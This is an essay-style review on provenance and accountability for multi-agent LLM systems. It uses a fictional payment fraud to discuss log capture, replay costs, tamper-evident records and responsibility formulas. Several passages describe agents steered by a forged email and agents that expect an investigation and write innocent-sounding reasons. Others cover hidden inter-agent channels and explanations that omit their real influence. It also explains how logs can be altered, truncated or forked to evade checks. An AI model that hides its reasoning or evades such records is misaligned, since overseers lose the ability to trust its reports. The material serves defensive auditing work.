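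The gain from re-runs is small, since the rise from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent is six more correct steps in 220 runs. For up to three suspected steps, the method replayed the run to that point, edited the request to steer the agent away from the supposed mistake, and examined the next three steps. It didn't continue the run to the end, because the researchers had found that many failures came from flaws in a system's design that one correction wouldn't fix. The result is therefore weak evidence about the value of re-running a case to the end.

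### Dependency explosion

Recording more doesn't help if the record ties every output to every input. Security investigators had this problem long before language-model agents existed. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a user who kept an email program and the Firefox browser open for 29 minutes, read 14 emails and visited 11 websites. One of the emails was a phishing message whose link led to a program that gave an attacker access to the computer.

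An ordinary system log treats each running program as one unit. The malicious file came from Firefox, and Firefox had made 225 connections, so the file seemed to depend on all of them. This problem is called *dependency explosion*, and it gets worse the longer a program runs, because each new output appears to depend on more inputs.

Lee and colleagues split each program's execution into units, one for each pass through its main loop, which usually handles one email or one request. They also logged when one unit handed work to another, because Firefox passes file saving to a different part of the program. The graph shrank from 354 edges to 23 and led straight to the phishing email. The extra logging slowed programs by less than 1.4 per cent and made the logs about 12 per cent larger.

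Where the splits go matters. An earlier method that started a new unit at each network read still left 145 edges and cut the path to the phishing email. *MPI*, a later system, has people mark the program's real tasks in its code instead of detecting loops automatically, and reports cleaner graphs with much lower overhead. Marking tasks this way should suit agents, whose developers normally know what counts as one task. If the payment agent runs all day and its log records the day as one unit, the graph links the 40,000-dollar transfer to every invoice the agent handled. Making each invoice a separate unit links the transfer to only one invoice.

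*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts a new unit whenever an agent receives an independent prompt. Its software works inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It reads each message to the model before encryption, gives the prompt a label, and attaches that label to any file or connection the agent then touches. Each new prompt gets a new label linked to the old one. In one test, an attacker had an agent install a scheduled job, which opened a connection to the attacker after the agent had exited. The label on the job's script still led back to the prompt. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how many links are false or missing.

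None of this helps within a single model call, where every passage in the context is still a possible source.

### What capture costs

Capturing a record while the agents run takes the fewest resources of any step. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) saves the input and output of each call to a model or tool. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) records processes and files from inside the kernel. *ProvLight* (2023) and *Towards Lightweight Data Integration using Multi-workflow Provenance and Data Observability* (2023) describe two older systems for scientific workflows, which record tasks and their data.

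| Measured by | Conditions | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Chawla and Koul | six small test agents with simulated models, records kept in memory | 23 microseconds per call |
| Cui and colleagues | an artificial burst of process and file operations on two machines, 90 rounds | 0.2 to 3.5% |
| Bao and colleagues | three programming tasks with Claude Code on one machine, five runs each | 4.5 to 8.0% |
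| *ProvLight* | cloud servers, 100 attributes per task | 0.24% for half-second tasks, 0.11% for five-second tasks |
| *Towards Lightweight Data Integration* | 100,000 short tasks that did nothing but wait, on 1,680 processor cores | 1.7% |

Recording takes a roughly fixed time per task, so it takes up a smaller share of the running time as tasks get longer. A model call often takes seconds, so the time added by recording it is hard to detect. When Chawla and Koul tried a real model on a laptop, calls averaged 3,136 milliseconds with recording on and 3,045 with it off, a difference well within the normal variation between calls.

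Recording from inside the kernel adds more overhead but captures events that an agent's own log misses. In a test by Cui and colleagues, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program read it later. Langfuse, which logs what happens inside an agent application, could trace the activity only as far as the file, while Agent-Warden's kernel record also covered the later read. But Agent-Warden doesn't record prompts, so an investigator would want both records.

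Inferring the edges afterwards takes much more computation than logging them. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested agents that build new memories from old ones. Logging the links took 1.8 milliseconds and 384 bytes per episode. Inferring them with a model took about 14 to 15 extra calls. A company should log the "used" edges as the agents run and infer edges only for the few cases that somebody investigates.

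### Storage and queries

*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured what eight agent frameworks leave on disk. The agents used the same model and tools to answer questions about ten documents of about 60 kilobytes each. LangGraph kept 5.10 megabytes per task, CrewAI kept 0.32, and SmolAgents kept nothing.

Bigger records weren't necessarily more useful. Six frameworks produced records ranging from 0.33 to 5.10 megabytes, and all six kept enough to rebuild the conversation behind each of the 194 model calls tested, given a separate log of where each call began and ended. Most of the six didn't store the agent's standing instructions, which were in the program's code, so a company also has to keep old versions of that code to recover them.

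Repeated copies take up much of the space. If an agent checks a file 200 times and its software saves the whole history after every check, it stores the first reading 200 times, the second 199 times, and so on, making 20,100 copies instead of 200. In a test like this with a 2-kilobyte file, LangGraph left 323 megabytes of data. One real task, in a supply-chain quoting system that Yu and colleagues examined, left 131 megabytes on disk after delivering 2.6 megabytes of files, though the median task left only 0.7 megabytes.

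The remedy is to store each block of text once, under its hash, and to use only the hash wherever the text appears again. This made the records 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller, and the restored files passed every check. At 10,000 tasks a day, LangGraph's records would take about 5 gigabytes instead of 51.

Queries are fast as long as they only follow recorded edges. Sequeira and colleagues report that Agent-Sentry's fixed checks on a run's provenance graph take less than 10 milliseconds in total, whereas each call to its model judge takes 1.2 seconds. ProvenanceGuard, the system in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), uses a model for the whole analysis. It makes 3.6 model calls per case on average, and took 2.9 seconds with a fast hosted model and 7.5 seconds with a small local one. These times are slow for a check before every payment but acceptable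 for investigating a payment afterwards.

### A budget for re-runs

Some replays don't need to run a model. Chawla and Koul's method can return every recorded answer from storage, or run chosen parts of the code live and take the rest from the record. One of their six test incidents is a payout to a substituted account. Replaying the recorded model call with the payment tool live shows whether a new account check would have blocked that payout, but not whether the model would have asked for the same payout again.

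Answering that requires the agents to make their decisions again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores everything before the chosen point from its log and calls the model only from there on. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) measured how much time restarting from a checkpoint, or saved state, saves on programming tasks of three or four long steps. Recovering from a failure took 201 seconds from the beginning and 101 seconds from the first checkpoint, which had taken about 4 seconds to create. A second checkpoint one step later saved no measurable time, partly because the first step contained most of the work. An investigator who wants to test a particular step still needs the state just before it, even if saving that state doesn't speed up recovery.

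Suppose that the payment took 60 steps and the investigator uses Shah's method, asking the agent to decide each step again 20 times and letting every re-run continue to the end. A re-run from the first step executes 60 steps, one from the second executes 59, and so on:

20 · (60 + 59 + … + 1) = 20 · 1,830 = 36,600 step executions

Without a saved starting point, each of the 1,200 re-runs would have to execute all 60 steps, for a total of 72,000.

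Shapley values cost far more. Suppose the investigator samples 100 orders. In each order, the software holds no steps at their recorded actions, then one, then two, up to 59. (Holding all 60 just gives the original run.) With 20 runs for each of these 60 sets, or *coalitions*, that makes

100 · 60 · 20 = 120,000 runs

The agents redo 3.66 million steps in those runs, a hundred times as many as in the simple test. At an assumed price of one cent per step, the simple test costs 366 dollars and the Shapley values cost 36,600 dollars, nearly as much as the fraudster took. Shah's software could skip some runs by reusing results when the same set appears in two orders, but it is designed not to, because the error margins would then look smaller than they are.

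Twenty runs also give only a rough estimate. If half of them end in a payment, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 22 percentage points, and halving it would take 80 runs.

The sensible way to save money is to test fewer steps. If the graph and the approval rule leave five decisions worth testing, each can be held or repeated, which gives only 32 combinations. Running each combination 20 times takes 640 runs, and the investigator no longer has to sample orders. However, the investigator may wrongly rule out a step before any re-run could show that it mattered.

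It also makes sense to spend this money quickly, before the provider changes or withdraws the model.

### Keeping less private text

Exact replay requires the full text of every prompt, which is also the text that does the most harm if it leaks. In the payment case, it would include bank details, staff names and anything else the agents read in the company's mailbox.

Chawla and Koul remove secrets before saving anything. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports filtering out file paths and possible personal identifiers and inspecting every trace by hand before publication, and it suggests replacing sensitive text with hashes or redacted versions where necessary. But removing too much makes attribution less accurate. In the paper's results, the judge found the right step in 30 per cent of runs with the inputs and 19 per cent without them.

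Removing a few names should do much less damage than removing whole inputs. But a privacy filter would remove the fraudster's account number, which is the best evidence linking the email to the payment. Replacing each account number with the same code wherever it appears would preserve the link, but it would also change the text, so a replay would no longer give the reviewers exactly what they had read.

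Another compromise is to delete the contents early and keep the hashes and edges for much longer, subject to any period the law sets. An investigator can then still follow the graph and check whether a supplier's copy of the email matches the one the intake agent received, but nobody can read the email or re-run the review from a hash. The company therefore has to keep the contents for at least as long as a fraud usually takes to be discovered. It may hear about this fraud only when the real contractor complains of an unpaid invoice, perhaps weeks later, and it should stop all deletion at that point.

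A plain hash can reveal the text it replaces. If a log contains a plain hash of c's answer, anyone who reads the log can hash "approved" and "refused" and see which one matches. Yu and colleagues recommend adding a *salt*, random data combined with the text before hashing, when revealing that two texts are the same would be sensitive. The company has to keep the salt secret to stop people from guessing short answers, and suppliers who use different salts can no longer match their records. Storing each text only once also complicates deletion, because removing one run's reference to an email leaves the email in place if another run uses it. The software has to count the references and delete the text when the last one is removed.

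A company could also keep detailed records only around irreversible actions, such as payments. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar, with argument-level records during the run for high-impact tools and lighter checks afterwards for low-risk question answering. But the payment came last, and when the forged email arrived at the first step, it wasn't yet possible to tell that it would lead to an irreversible action.

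A temporary store would solve this. The company keeps everything in full for a few weeks, and whenever an agent makes a payment, software traces the graph backward from the payment and copies everything on the path into a longer-lasting record. The rest expires. A silent monitor isn't on that path, so the company has to specify that the monitor's inputs and settings be copied too. The method also depends on the graph having every edge, because if the one from the extraction step to the email is missing, the software will keep both approvals and delete the forgery.

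## Protecting the record against tampering and omission

The analysis so far depends on records that the parties under investigation may have written. In the fictional payment fraud, the supplier that built both reviewers also keeps their logs, and it would benefit greatly if the log for c showed "refused". The company might prefer that nobody find out who decided that one approval was enough. Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty, for example when a program crashes before it saves an entry.

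A record can fail in four ways, and a defence against one of them may do nothing about the others:

| Failure | Example from the payment case | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| an altered entry | after the loss, somebody changes c's "approved" to "refused" | a hash or signature that no longer matches |
| a missing entry | d's approval is not in the log | a broken chain if somebody deleted it; a gap in the numbering or another party's record if it never reached the log |
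| an entry that was false when written | the payment log gives the contractor's real account number, but the money went elsewhere | an independent record, such as the bank's |
| an action that no recorder saw | the intake agent influences c through a shared file that nobody logs | only its effects, if anyone notices them |

*Integrity* means that nobody has altered a recorded entry, and *completeness* means that no entry is missing. The best-developed methods protect integrity, and few systems for agents use even those. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades records on four levels: unprotected, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any cryptographic or other tamper-evident protection. A company has to add this protection before an incident, because adding it afterward can't rule out earlier edits.

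### Chaining the entries together

Pakhomov and Nijkamp used hashes to compare snapshots, and the same short codes can protect a log. The usual function, SHA-256, turns any text into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. Suppose that the log of the payment has four entries and H is the hash function:

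| Entry | Text | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the intake agent extracted the new bank details | h₁ = H(start value, entry 1) |
| 2 | c approved the change | h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2) |
| 3 | d approved the change | h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3) |
| 4 | p sent 40,000 dollars | h₄ = H(h₃, entry 4) |

After the loss, somebody changes entry 2 to "c refused the change". An investigator recalculates the hashes in order, starting with entry 1. The first matches h₁, but the hash of h₁ and the altered entry doesn't match the stored h₂, so the check fails at entry 2. If the forger replaces h₂ as well, entry 2 passes and the check fails at entry 3, because h₃ depends on the old h₂. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 also makes the check fail.

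*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) provides a small open-source library that works this way. The library's checking function replays the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch.

However, a forger who can edit the whole file can recalculate h₂, h₃ and h₄, and every check will then pass. Cutting entries off the end is even easier, because a log that stops after entry 3 is still a valid chain but omits the payment. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain reveals this kind of cut, but it does so only if someone has kept a hash from after the cut for comparison.

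A secret key makes forgery harder, because only someone with the key can calculate a *keyed hash*. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests five kinds of tampering on keyed logs of ten entries, including deletions, reorderings and a forged first entry with the next link adjusted to match. The check caught all 500 attempts. This result follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly shows that the code works. The test also assumes that the forger doesn't have the key, but a supplier normally has the key to its own log.

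*Digital signatures* are more useful in a dispute because anyone can check one with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can make one. They still don't prevent the supplier from signing a second, more flattering version of the log.

These methods are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey described a scheme for protecting logs on a machine that an attacker might later take over. The machine derives a new secret key after every entry and destroys the old one, so the attacker can't forge earlier entries without detection. Hasan, Sion and Winslett (2009) applied similar ideas to provenance in *The Case of the Fake Picasso*. In their system, everyone who changes a document adds a signed entry linked to the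 previous one. This slowed typical workloads by 1 to 13 per cent.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

Checking a hash chain means going through all the entries, and a supplier won't want to hand over a log full of its other customers' business. A *Merkle tree* lets the supplier prove that a single entry is in the log. With the same four entries, the supplier builds the tree as follows:

1. It hashes each entry separately, which gives L₁, L₂, L₃ and L₄.
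2. It hashes these in pairs: A = H(L₁, L₂) and B = H(L₃, L₄).
3. It hashes the two results into the *root*: R = H(A, B).

The supplier publishes the root R soon after the payment. To prove later that the log contains c's approval, the supplier hands over entry 2, L₁ and B. The investigator hashes the entry to get L₂, combines L₁ and L₂ into A, combines A and B into a root, and compares that root with the published R. If someone has changed the entry to "refused", L₂, A and the recomputed root will all be different, and the root will not match R.

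Such a proof, called an *inclusion proof*, stays small because doubling the log's size adds only one hash to the proof. For a log with 2²⁰ entries (about a million), the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

A second kind of proof, the *consistency proof*, is a short list of hashes showing that the tree for a growing log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. *NovaFabric* credits Crosby and Wallach with a structure that makes both kinds of proof efficient, and Certificate Transparency with using such logs across the internet. Certificate Transparency is a public system for logging the certificates that verify websites' identities. A website's owner can search the logs and find certificates they never requested, although the system can't stop somebody from issuing a false one.

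### Keeping the root out of the supplier's hands

If the supplier can replace the published root, none of these checks will catch it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that an append-only log still requires trust in its operator if it stays within the operator's own systems.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, therefore publish roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. Their software groups events into batches and builds a Merkle tree for each. If Mₜ is the root of batch t, it publishes

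Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

Each published value depends on the one before, so deleting a whole batch leaves a visible break. The software also writes every event in one fixed format before hashing it, because saving the same fields in a different order would otherwise look like tampering.

Recording took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events with batches of 100. On artificial workloads, the checks detected every edit, deletion and reordering without false alarms. They also detected every *fork*, in which an operator shows different people different versions of the log.

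Bindschaedler and colleagues don't think everybody needs a blockchain. Write-once storage is enough for an internal audit. If the parties can agree in advance on a timestamping service or a public log, that may be cheaper and simpler. This probably applies to the company in the payment case, which already has contracts with all three suppliers. It could require them to send one another their latest roots every few minutes.

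A supplier that publishes a root once an hour can rewrite anything it has recorded since the last root. If an attacker controls the recording machine, new entries may be false from the start, however often the machine publishes. The root also can't restore a lost log, so the contracts would have to specify who keeps copies of the log.

### What an intact chain can leave out

If d's approval never reaches the logging software, the chain runs from c's approval straight to the payment, and every hash still matches. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals for this reason. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) holds that completeness needs a separate test, because hash chains and signatures protect only recorded entries.

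Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing the agent's log with an independent record in both directions. In the payment case, the bank's statement is an obvious choice because every transfer has to go through the bank. A transfer that appears only on the statement is missing from the log, and one that appears only in the log probably never happened. If the two records give different account numbers for the same transfer, at least one is false.

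Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with a made-up firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation in the chat window, and the mail gateway's log confirms delivery. But the log of the server that issues permissions shows no permission for that email. If the server's log is complete, this refutes the firm's claim. For another email, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour during a storage move. They call that case undecidable, which is better than letting the firm benefit from its own missing record.

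The example also shows that the line "c approved" is weak evidence, because it would fit any account number. If an approval service had signed c's decision together with the account number and the amount, nobody could later attach the approval to a different payment. This wouldn't have prevented the fraud, since c approved the fraudster's number, but it would have settled any dispute about which number c approved.

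Some important facts never appear in an agent's run. For example, people at the company decided, perhaps months earlier, that one approval was enough. Ojewale and colleagues put such decisions in the same chain as the technical events, with the name of the person who made each one, their reasons and any conditions. For records held by different organisations, they suggest *signed pointers*, which identify an entry and give a few harmless details without revealing the rest. They say this establishes the order of events but not what caused them.

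### HANSARD's recorders

The bank can confirm the transfer, but no bank keeps a record of the reviews. HANSARD, the design by Sardianos and colleagues, is meant to supply independent records of what happens between and inside the agents. It considers three kinds of adversary:

- an outside attacker, who manipulates agents through the text they read but doesn't touch the logs
- an agent that expects an investigation, and may write innocent-sounding reasons or spread a harmful act across several agents
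- a colluding recorder, who controls part of the logging and can omit, reorder or invent entries

The fraudster in the payment case is an outside attacker, and a supplier that doctors its logs afterwards is a colluding recorder.

HANSARD places recorders at five points that an agent has to pass through in order to act:

| Point | What the recorder could capture in the payment case |
|---|---|
| model call | everything in c's context, and its answer |
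| tool call | the instruction to send 40,000 dollars |
| message between agents | each approval on its way to p |
| memory write | the new bank details, if an agent saved them for later |
| delegation | the handing of the review to c and d |

The recorders are not agents, so instructions hidden in an email can't steer them. They keep their signing keys in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that the rest of the machine's software can't read.

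Each recorder chains its entries and numbers them separately for every channel. If the messages from d to p go from 41 to 43, number 42 is missing, and the software can raise an alarm as soon as 43 arrives. If the missing message was the last on its channel, the gap appears only when another one arrives. This numbering would especially help with the silent fraud monitor, whose empty log could otherwise mean either that it never ran or that somebody lost its records. If the numbers for the monitor's model calls continue without a gap from the day before the payment to the day after, and none of those calls concerns the payment, the monitor probably never checked it.

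Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can defeat a colluding recorder within a single organisation. They want each organisation to publish its own roots, so that a false record in one contradicts a record in another. If the reviewers' supplier erased c's approval, the payment supplier's recorder would still have the message. The contradiction alone wouldn't show which supplier was lying, but a signature from the reviewers' side on the original message would. This approach gives less protection to records of what only one supplier could see, such as the text in c's context.

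Recorders also miss anything that doesn't pass through them. Two agents that communicate through a hidden code or an unlisted tool leave no gap in the numbering. Sardianos and colleagues therefore ask deployers to list the unrecorded channels in advance, and expect hidden influence to show up only indirectly, for example in a higher synergy residual.

HANSARD is, by its own description, "an architecture, not a system". Nobody has reported building it, and its effect on speed at full production volume is unknown. Some of its parts exist, however. *Auditable Agents* reports results for Aegis, software that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps signed, hash-chained records. These steps added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, which is very little compared with the time a model call takes. But Aegis covers only one of HANSARD's five points, and it identifies the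 acting agent more reliably than the chain of delegation behind the action.

### The Adaptive Accountability Framework

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with multi-agent systems (MAS). Its Adaptive Accountability Framework records what agents do, detects harmful patterns, works out which agents are responsible and corrects them. In the full design, each record is 40 bytes and contains hashes of what an agent observed and did. Servers sign a Merkle root every 256 steps.

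Alqithami tested the framework in 87,480 simulated runs of two simple games. In one, agents request shares of a limited resource and break a rule by taking too much. In the other, they break a rule by contributing too little to a common fund. The agents are small programs that learn by trial and error, not language models. Adding the framework to the agents' learning method reduced rule-breaking in 96 per cent of the 324 combinations of settings, by a median of 11.9 per cent.

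Alqithami also made up to 10 per cent of the agents adversarial. The framework raised an alarm after a median of 71 steps. With 10 per cent adversarial agents, it correctly ranked the most responsible agent first in 97 per cent of the runs in which it produced a ranking. The corrections depended on attribution. In one standard setting of the resource game, removing attribution left rule-breaking as high as it was without the framework.

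The simulations don't show that the record can withstand tampering, because they used an ordinary append-only log without signatures. Alqithami regards signing as a separate engineering choice that a company can make later. That is reasonable for a test of detection, but the 97 per cent applies only to agents that misbehaved in the game and left the log alone. Alqithami acknowledges that agents that forge ledger messages might defeat the design.

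The full design would also make omissions harder to interpret. When the network is busy, it drops less important records, keeping them only temporarily on the agent's own machine. An investigator who found a gap couldn't tell whether the network had been busy or an agent had hidden records, unless the system also logged what it had dropped.

### An agent's account of its own reasons

A signed log can prove that c wrote "the sender is a known contractor" at 9:10 and that nobody has altered the sentence since, but not that c approved the change for that reason.

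Sardianos and colleagues cite an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which models' explanations omitted a known influence on their answers. The researchers gave the models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then became more likely to choose A on a new question, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. Anyone relying on those explanations would have missed its influence.

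Wang and colleagues point out that a stated reason isn't an observation of the computation behind the decision, and that a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions. An agent that expects to be investigated might also deliberately write a harmless reason. And the forged email could have led c both to approve the change and to give a sensible-sounding reason for it.

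HANSARD stores such explanations as data items without causal edges. Bindschaedler and colleagues log the proposed action and the sources the agent retrieved, but leave out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. Leaving it out seems too strict where the contract allows logging, because an investigator can use a stated reason to decide what to test. If c wrote that it relied on the contractor's name, the investigator can run the review again without the name. And if d read c's explanation before approving, that explanation was an input to d's decision, whether or not it was true.

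### When only the text survives

People often copy an agent's output into a report or an email, and the log doesn't travel with it. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, try to recover who wrote which passage from the text alone. Their method, Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), gives each agent a secret key and works in three steps:

1. While an agent writes, software slightly changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens, in a pattern that depends on the agent's key and the preceding text.
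2. An auditor who holds all the keys later scores the text against each one, averaging over windows of 64 tokens.
3. Where the best-matching key changes, the auditor marks a boundary, and then assigns each passage to the agent whose key fits it best.

The tests of IET used teams of four to six agents, all running on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. IET attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the tokens to the right agent, depending on the team. GPT-5 mini, which had the text but no keys, attributed only 19 to 32 per cent correctly. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to use one key per agent, reached 74 to 84 per cent, so most of IET's advantage over GPT-5 mini comes from giving each agent its own key. The marks didn't noticeably reduce the model's accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics.

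In a second test, Llama 3.1 8B had to identify the agent at fault in failed runs from the Who&When benchmark after the agents' names had been removed. It was right in 21.5 to 24.5 per cent of runs when IET had restored the identities, compared with 0 to 4.2 per cent without IET. This comparison overstates IET's benefit, because a model can hardly name the right agent when the transcript contains no names. Random guessing among the named agents does better than 24.5 per cent on the benchmark's short runs, which this test mainly used. A stronger model might make better use of the recovered names, though.

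The marks survive some rewriting. When the passage boundaries were already known, translating the text into French and back lowered token accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points, and translating it into Chinese and back lowered it by about 5. Replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text lowered it by 5.6 points.

IET assumes that all the agents cooperate, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not study deliberate forgery or removal of the marks. It can therefore help when a log is lost by accident, but it may not help when the supplier is under suspicion, because the supplier controls the software that adds the marks. The method also needs a reasonable amount of text. It might show which reviewer wrote a disputed paragraph, but if c's whole output was the word "approved", that would be far too little to identify its author.

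## Naming the people and organisations answerable

A well-protected record and careful re-runs could establish that both reviewers approved the forged bank details, and that the fraudster would have got nothing if both had refused. Those findings wouldn't settle who should bear the loss. The bank that carried out the transfer was also a but-for cause, because the transfer couldn't have happened without it, but it may have done nothing wrong.

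To get from a cause to a party that has to answer for it, an investigator needs to know more about each party:

- *Control*: could it have changed what the component did, or stopped it?
- *Foreseeability*: should it have expected this kind of harm?
- *Duty*: was preventing the harm its job, under a contract, a law or ordinary standards of care?

In the fictional payment fraud, the answers might look like this, assuming that the company runs the fraud monitor itself:

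| Party | What it controlled | What it should have expected | Possible source of a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| intake supplier | how agent a reads emails and flags changes | forged emails with new bank details | a promise to flag suspicious changes |
| reviewers' supplier | how c and d decide | the same, and that two copies would make the same mistakes | a contract to check changes |
| payment supplier | whether p follows the approval rule | that some approved changes would be bad | a contract to pay what the company approves |
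| the company | the approval rule, the monitor, and whether anyone phones the contractor | the same as the reviewers' supplier | its own payment policy |

The trace contains almost nothing in the last two columns. An investigator finds those answers in contracts, product documentation, earlier complaints and industry warnings.

### Responsibility as a formula

Hu and colleagues, who call provenance a necessary condition for responsible agents, want to make at least part of this judgment computable. They start with a list that maps each party to the components it developed, deployed or maintains. For a party p, a harm ω and a run τ, they define the party's *causal contribution* as

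κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋p]

The first term is the probability of the harm in the run as it happened. The second is its probability in a run with p's relevant decisions removed or neutralised and, as far as that makes sense, everything else unchanged. If the harm was certain and would have had a probability of 0.3 without p's decisions, p's contribution is 0.7.

Hu and colleagues then ask which harms a reasonably informed party in p's role should have foreseen, given the information it had or could be expected to have. They use this objective standard so that a supplier can't avoid responsibility by skipping its safety assessment and claiming ignorance.

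A party's responsibility, ρ, is a number from 0 to 1 that has to meet these conditions:

- *Proportionality*: ρ is proportional to κ if the party should have foreseen the harm, and 0 if not.
- *Completeness*: all the parties' shares, plus a *residual institutional responsibility*, add up to 1.
- *Non-evasion*: a party that made a positive contribution to a foreseeable harm can't have a share of 0.

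The remaining responsibility belongs to institutions that could have closed the gap through standards, certification, monitoring or compensation, and failed to. In the payment case, this might be a standards body that had the authority to require a phone call before any change of bank details but never did.

### Two reviewers, one supplier

The result for the reviewers depends on whether the investigator removes components or parties. Removing c leaves d's approval, so c's contribution is 1 − 1 = 0, and the same goes for d. But the same supplier built both, so removing its decisions removes both approvals, and its contribution is 1 − 0 = 1. Adding the separate contributions of c and d would give the supplier a total of 0 and clear it of responsibility.

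Hu and colleagues define κ for parties, which gives the right answer here. Elsewhere they describe working out each component's contribution and then mapping it to a party, which gives the wrong answer.

Shapley values are less extreme, but they also change. With the forged email as background, each reviewer's share was 1/12, so their supplier's share is 1/6 if the investigator counts components. If the investigator counts suppliers, there are three of them and the payment needed all three, so each gets 1/3. For a loss of 40,000 dollars, the difference is considerable:

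| Supplier | Share, counting components | Share, counting suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| intake | 5/12, or about $16,700 | 1/3, or about $13,300 |
| payment | 5/12, or about $16,700 | 1/3, or about $13,300 |
| reviewers | 1/6, or about $6,700 | 1/3, or about $13,300 |

Counting suppliers seems clearly better for deciding who pays, because a supplier shouldn't owe half as much just for selling the company a second copy with the same blind spots.

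Grouping by supplier doesn't help if two unrelated firms built the reviewers. Each firm's contribution is 0, and the non-evasion condition doesn't apply because it covers only parties whose contribution is above 0. Both firms' reviewers approved a forgery, but neither firm has any responsibility under the formula. This is the problem of over-determination, applied to companies instead of agents. It also gives a supplier a reason to put its second reviewer in a subsidiary, so an investigator should group components by who controlled them, whatever name is on the contract.

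Grouping can also go too far. Suppose all four agents ran on one company's language model. Neutralising the model stops all four, so the developer has a contribution of 1, even though it may not have known that anyone was using the model to pay invoices. The developer's best defence is to contest foreseeability and duty.

The company's own contribution depends on which of its decisions the investigator changes. If its rule had required both approvals instead of one, the payment would still have gone through, because both reviewers approved, so the rule contributed 0. Phoning the contractor on a number already on file would have stopped the payment, so leaving out that call contributed 1. The result for the rule changes if the investigator re-runs the reviewers instead of keeping their recorded approvals. If each reviewer would independently approve the forgery half the time, the probability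 of the payment is 0.75 when one approval is enough and 0.25 when both are required, so the rule contributed 0.5.

### What the formula leaves open

The conditions don't determine the shares. Suppose, ignoring the company for simplicity, that each of the three suppliers contributed 1 and should have foreseen the fraud. Proportionality makes their shares equal, but the shares could be 1/3 each with nothing left over, or 1/5 each with 2/5 left for institutions. Both satisfy every condition, because Hu and colleagues define the residual only as whatever the individual shares don't cover. It is also unclear who bears the residual if no institution had the power to prevent the harm.

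The formula sets foreseeability to either 1 or 0, so it treats a supplier that ignored ten warnings about forged emails the same as one that should have worked out the danger for itself. It also has no separate term for duty. The payment supplier and the reviewers' supplier both contributed 1 to a foreseeable kind of loss, but only the second had the job of checking the change.

Duty could come in through the *responsibility tensor*, a table with three directions: parties, harms and "dimensions" of responsibility. Hu and colleagues list eight dimensions, including law, professional standards and ethics. Each entry is a party's responsibility for one harm along one dimension, and the overall share is a weighted sum:

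ρ(p, ω) = Σ wₖ · R[p, ω, dₖ], where the weights wₖ add up to 1

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the reviewers' supplier scores 0.6 for standards and 0.2 for professionalism, and the other dimensions don't apply. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give 0.5, and swapping them gives 0.3. That difference is worth 8,000 dollars in this case, so the parties need to agree on the weights before anything goes wrong, as Hu and colleagues recommend. They want each party to write a *responsibility envelope* before deployment, setting out its obligations and the limits on when it may intervene. The envelope is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because a written obligation is much easier to apply after a fraud than a tensor is.

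The scores still need a source. In Hu and colleagues' example, an agent carries out tasks on websites while a monitor sorts the run, as it happens, into states with different risks of failure. One state, in which the agent types a misaligned search query, has a risk of 0.510. Another, in which it opens a new tab and goes to Google, has a risk of 0.434. Hu and colleagues assign the first to the skill developer, for not specifying where the agent may search, and the second to the platform operator, for not restricting where it may go. They also assign a share to the agent's developer, for not testing the combination.

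Nothing in the monitor's output supports these assignments. The agent's developer could equally have restricted the searches, and the example includes no contract or documentation showing whose job that was. The riskiest state in the data, an early return to the homepage with a risk of 0.857, isn't assigned to anyone. The risk scores estimate only how likely a run is to fail given what has happened so far. Measuring a party's causal contribution also requires the probability of failure without that party's decisions, which the monitor doesn't estimate. The example shows that software can detect likely failures early, but people still chose the responsible parties by judgment.

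Hu and colleagues answer two objections to their programme. The first is that the cost of detailed provenance would slow down useful products and favour big companies. They reply that the real obstacle to adoption is lack of trust, and point to research on self-driving cars, where they say cities that put safety and transparency first have deployed faster. This may be right about adoption in general, but it doesn't help a small supplier that has to pay for records whose benefits are shared by the whole industry. A better reply is that the re-runs are the expensive part, and they are needed only after something goes wrong.

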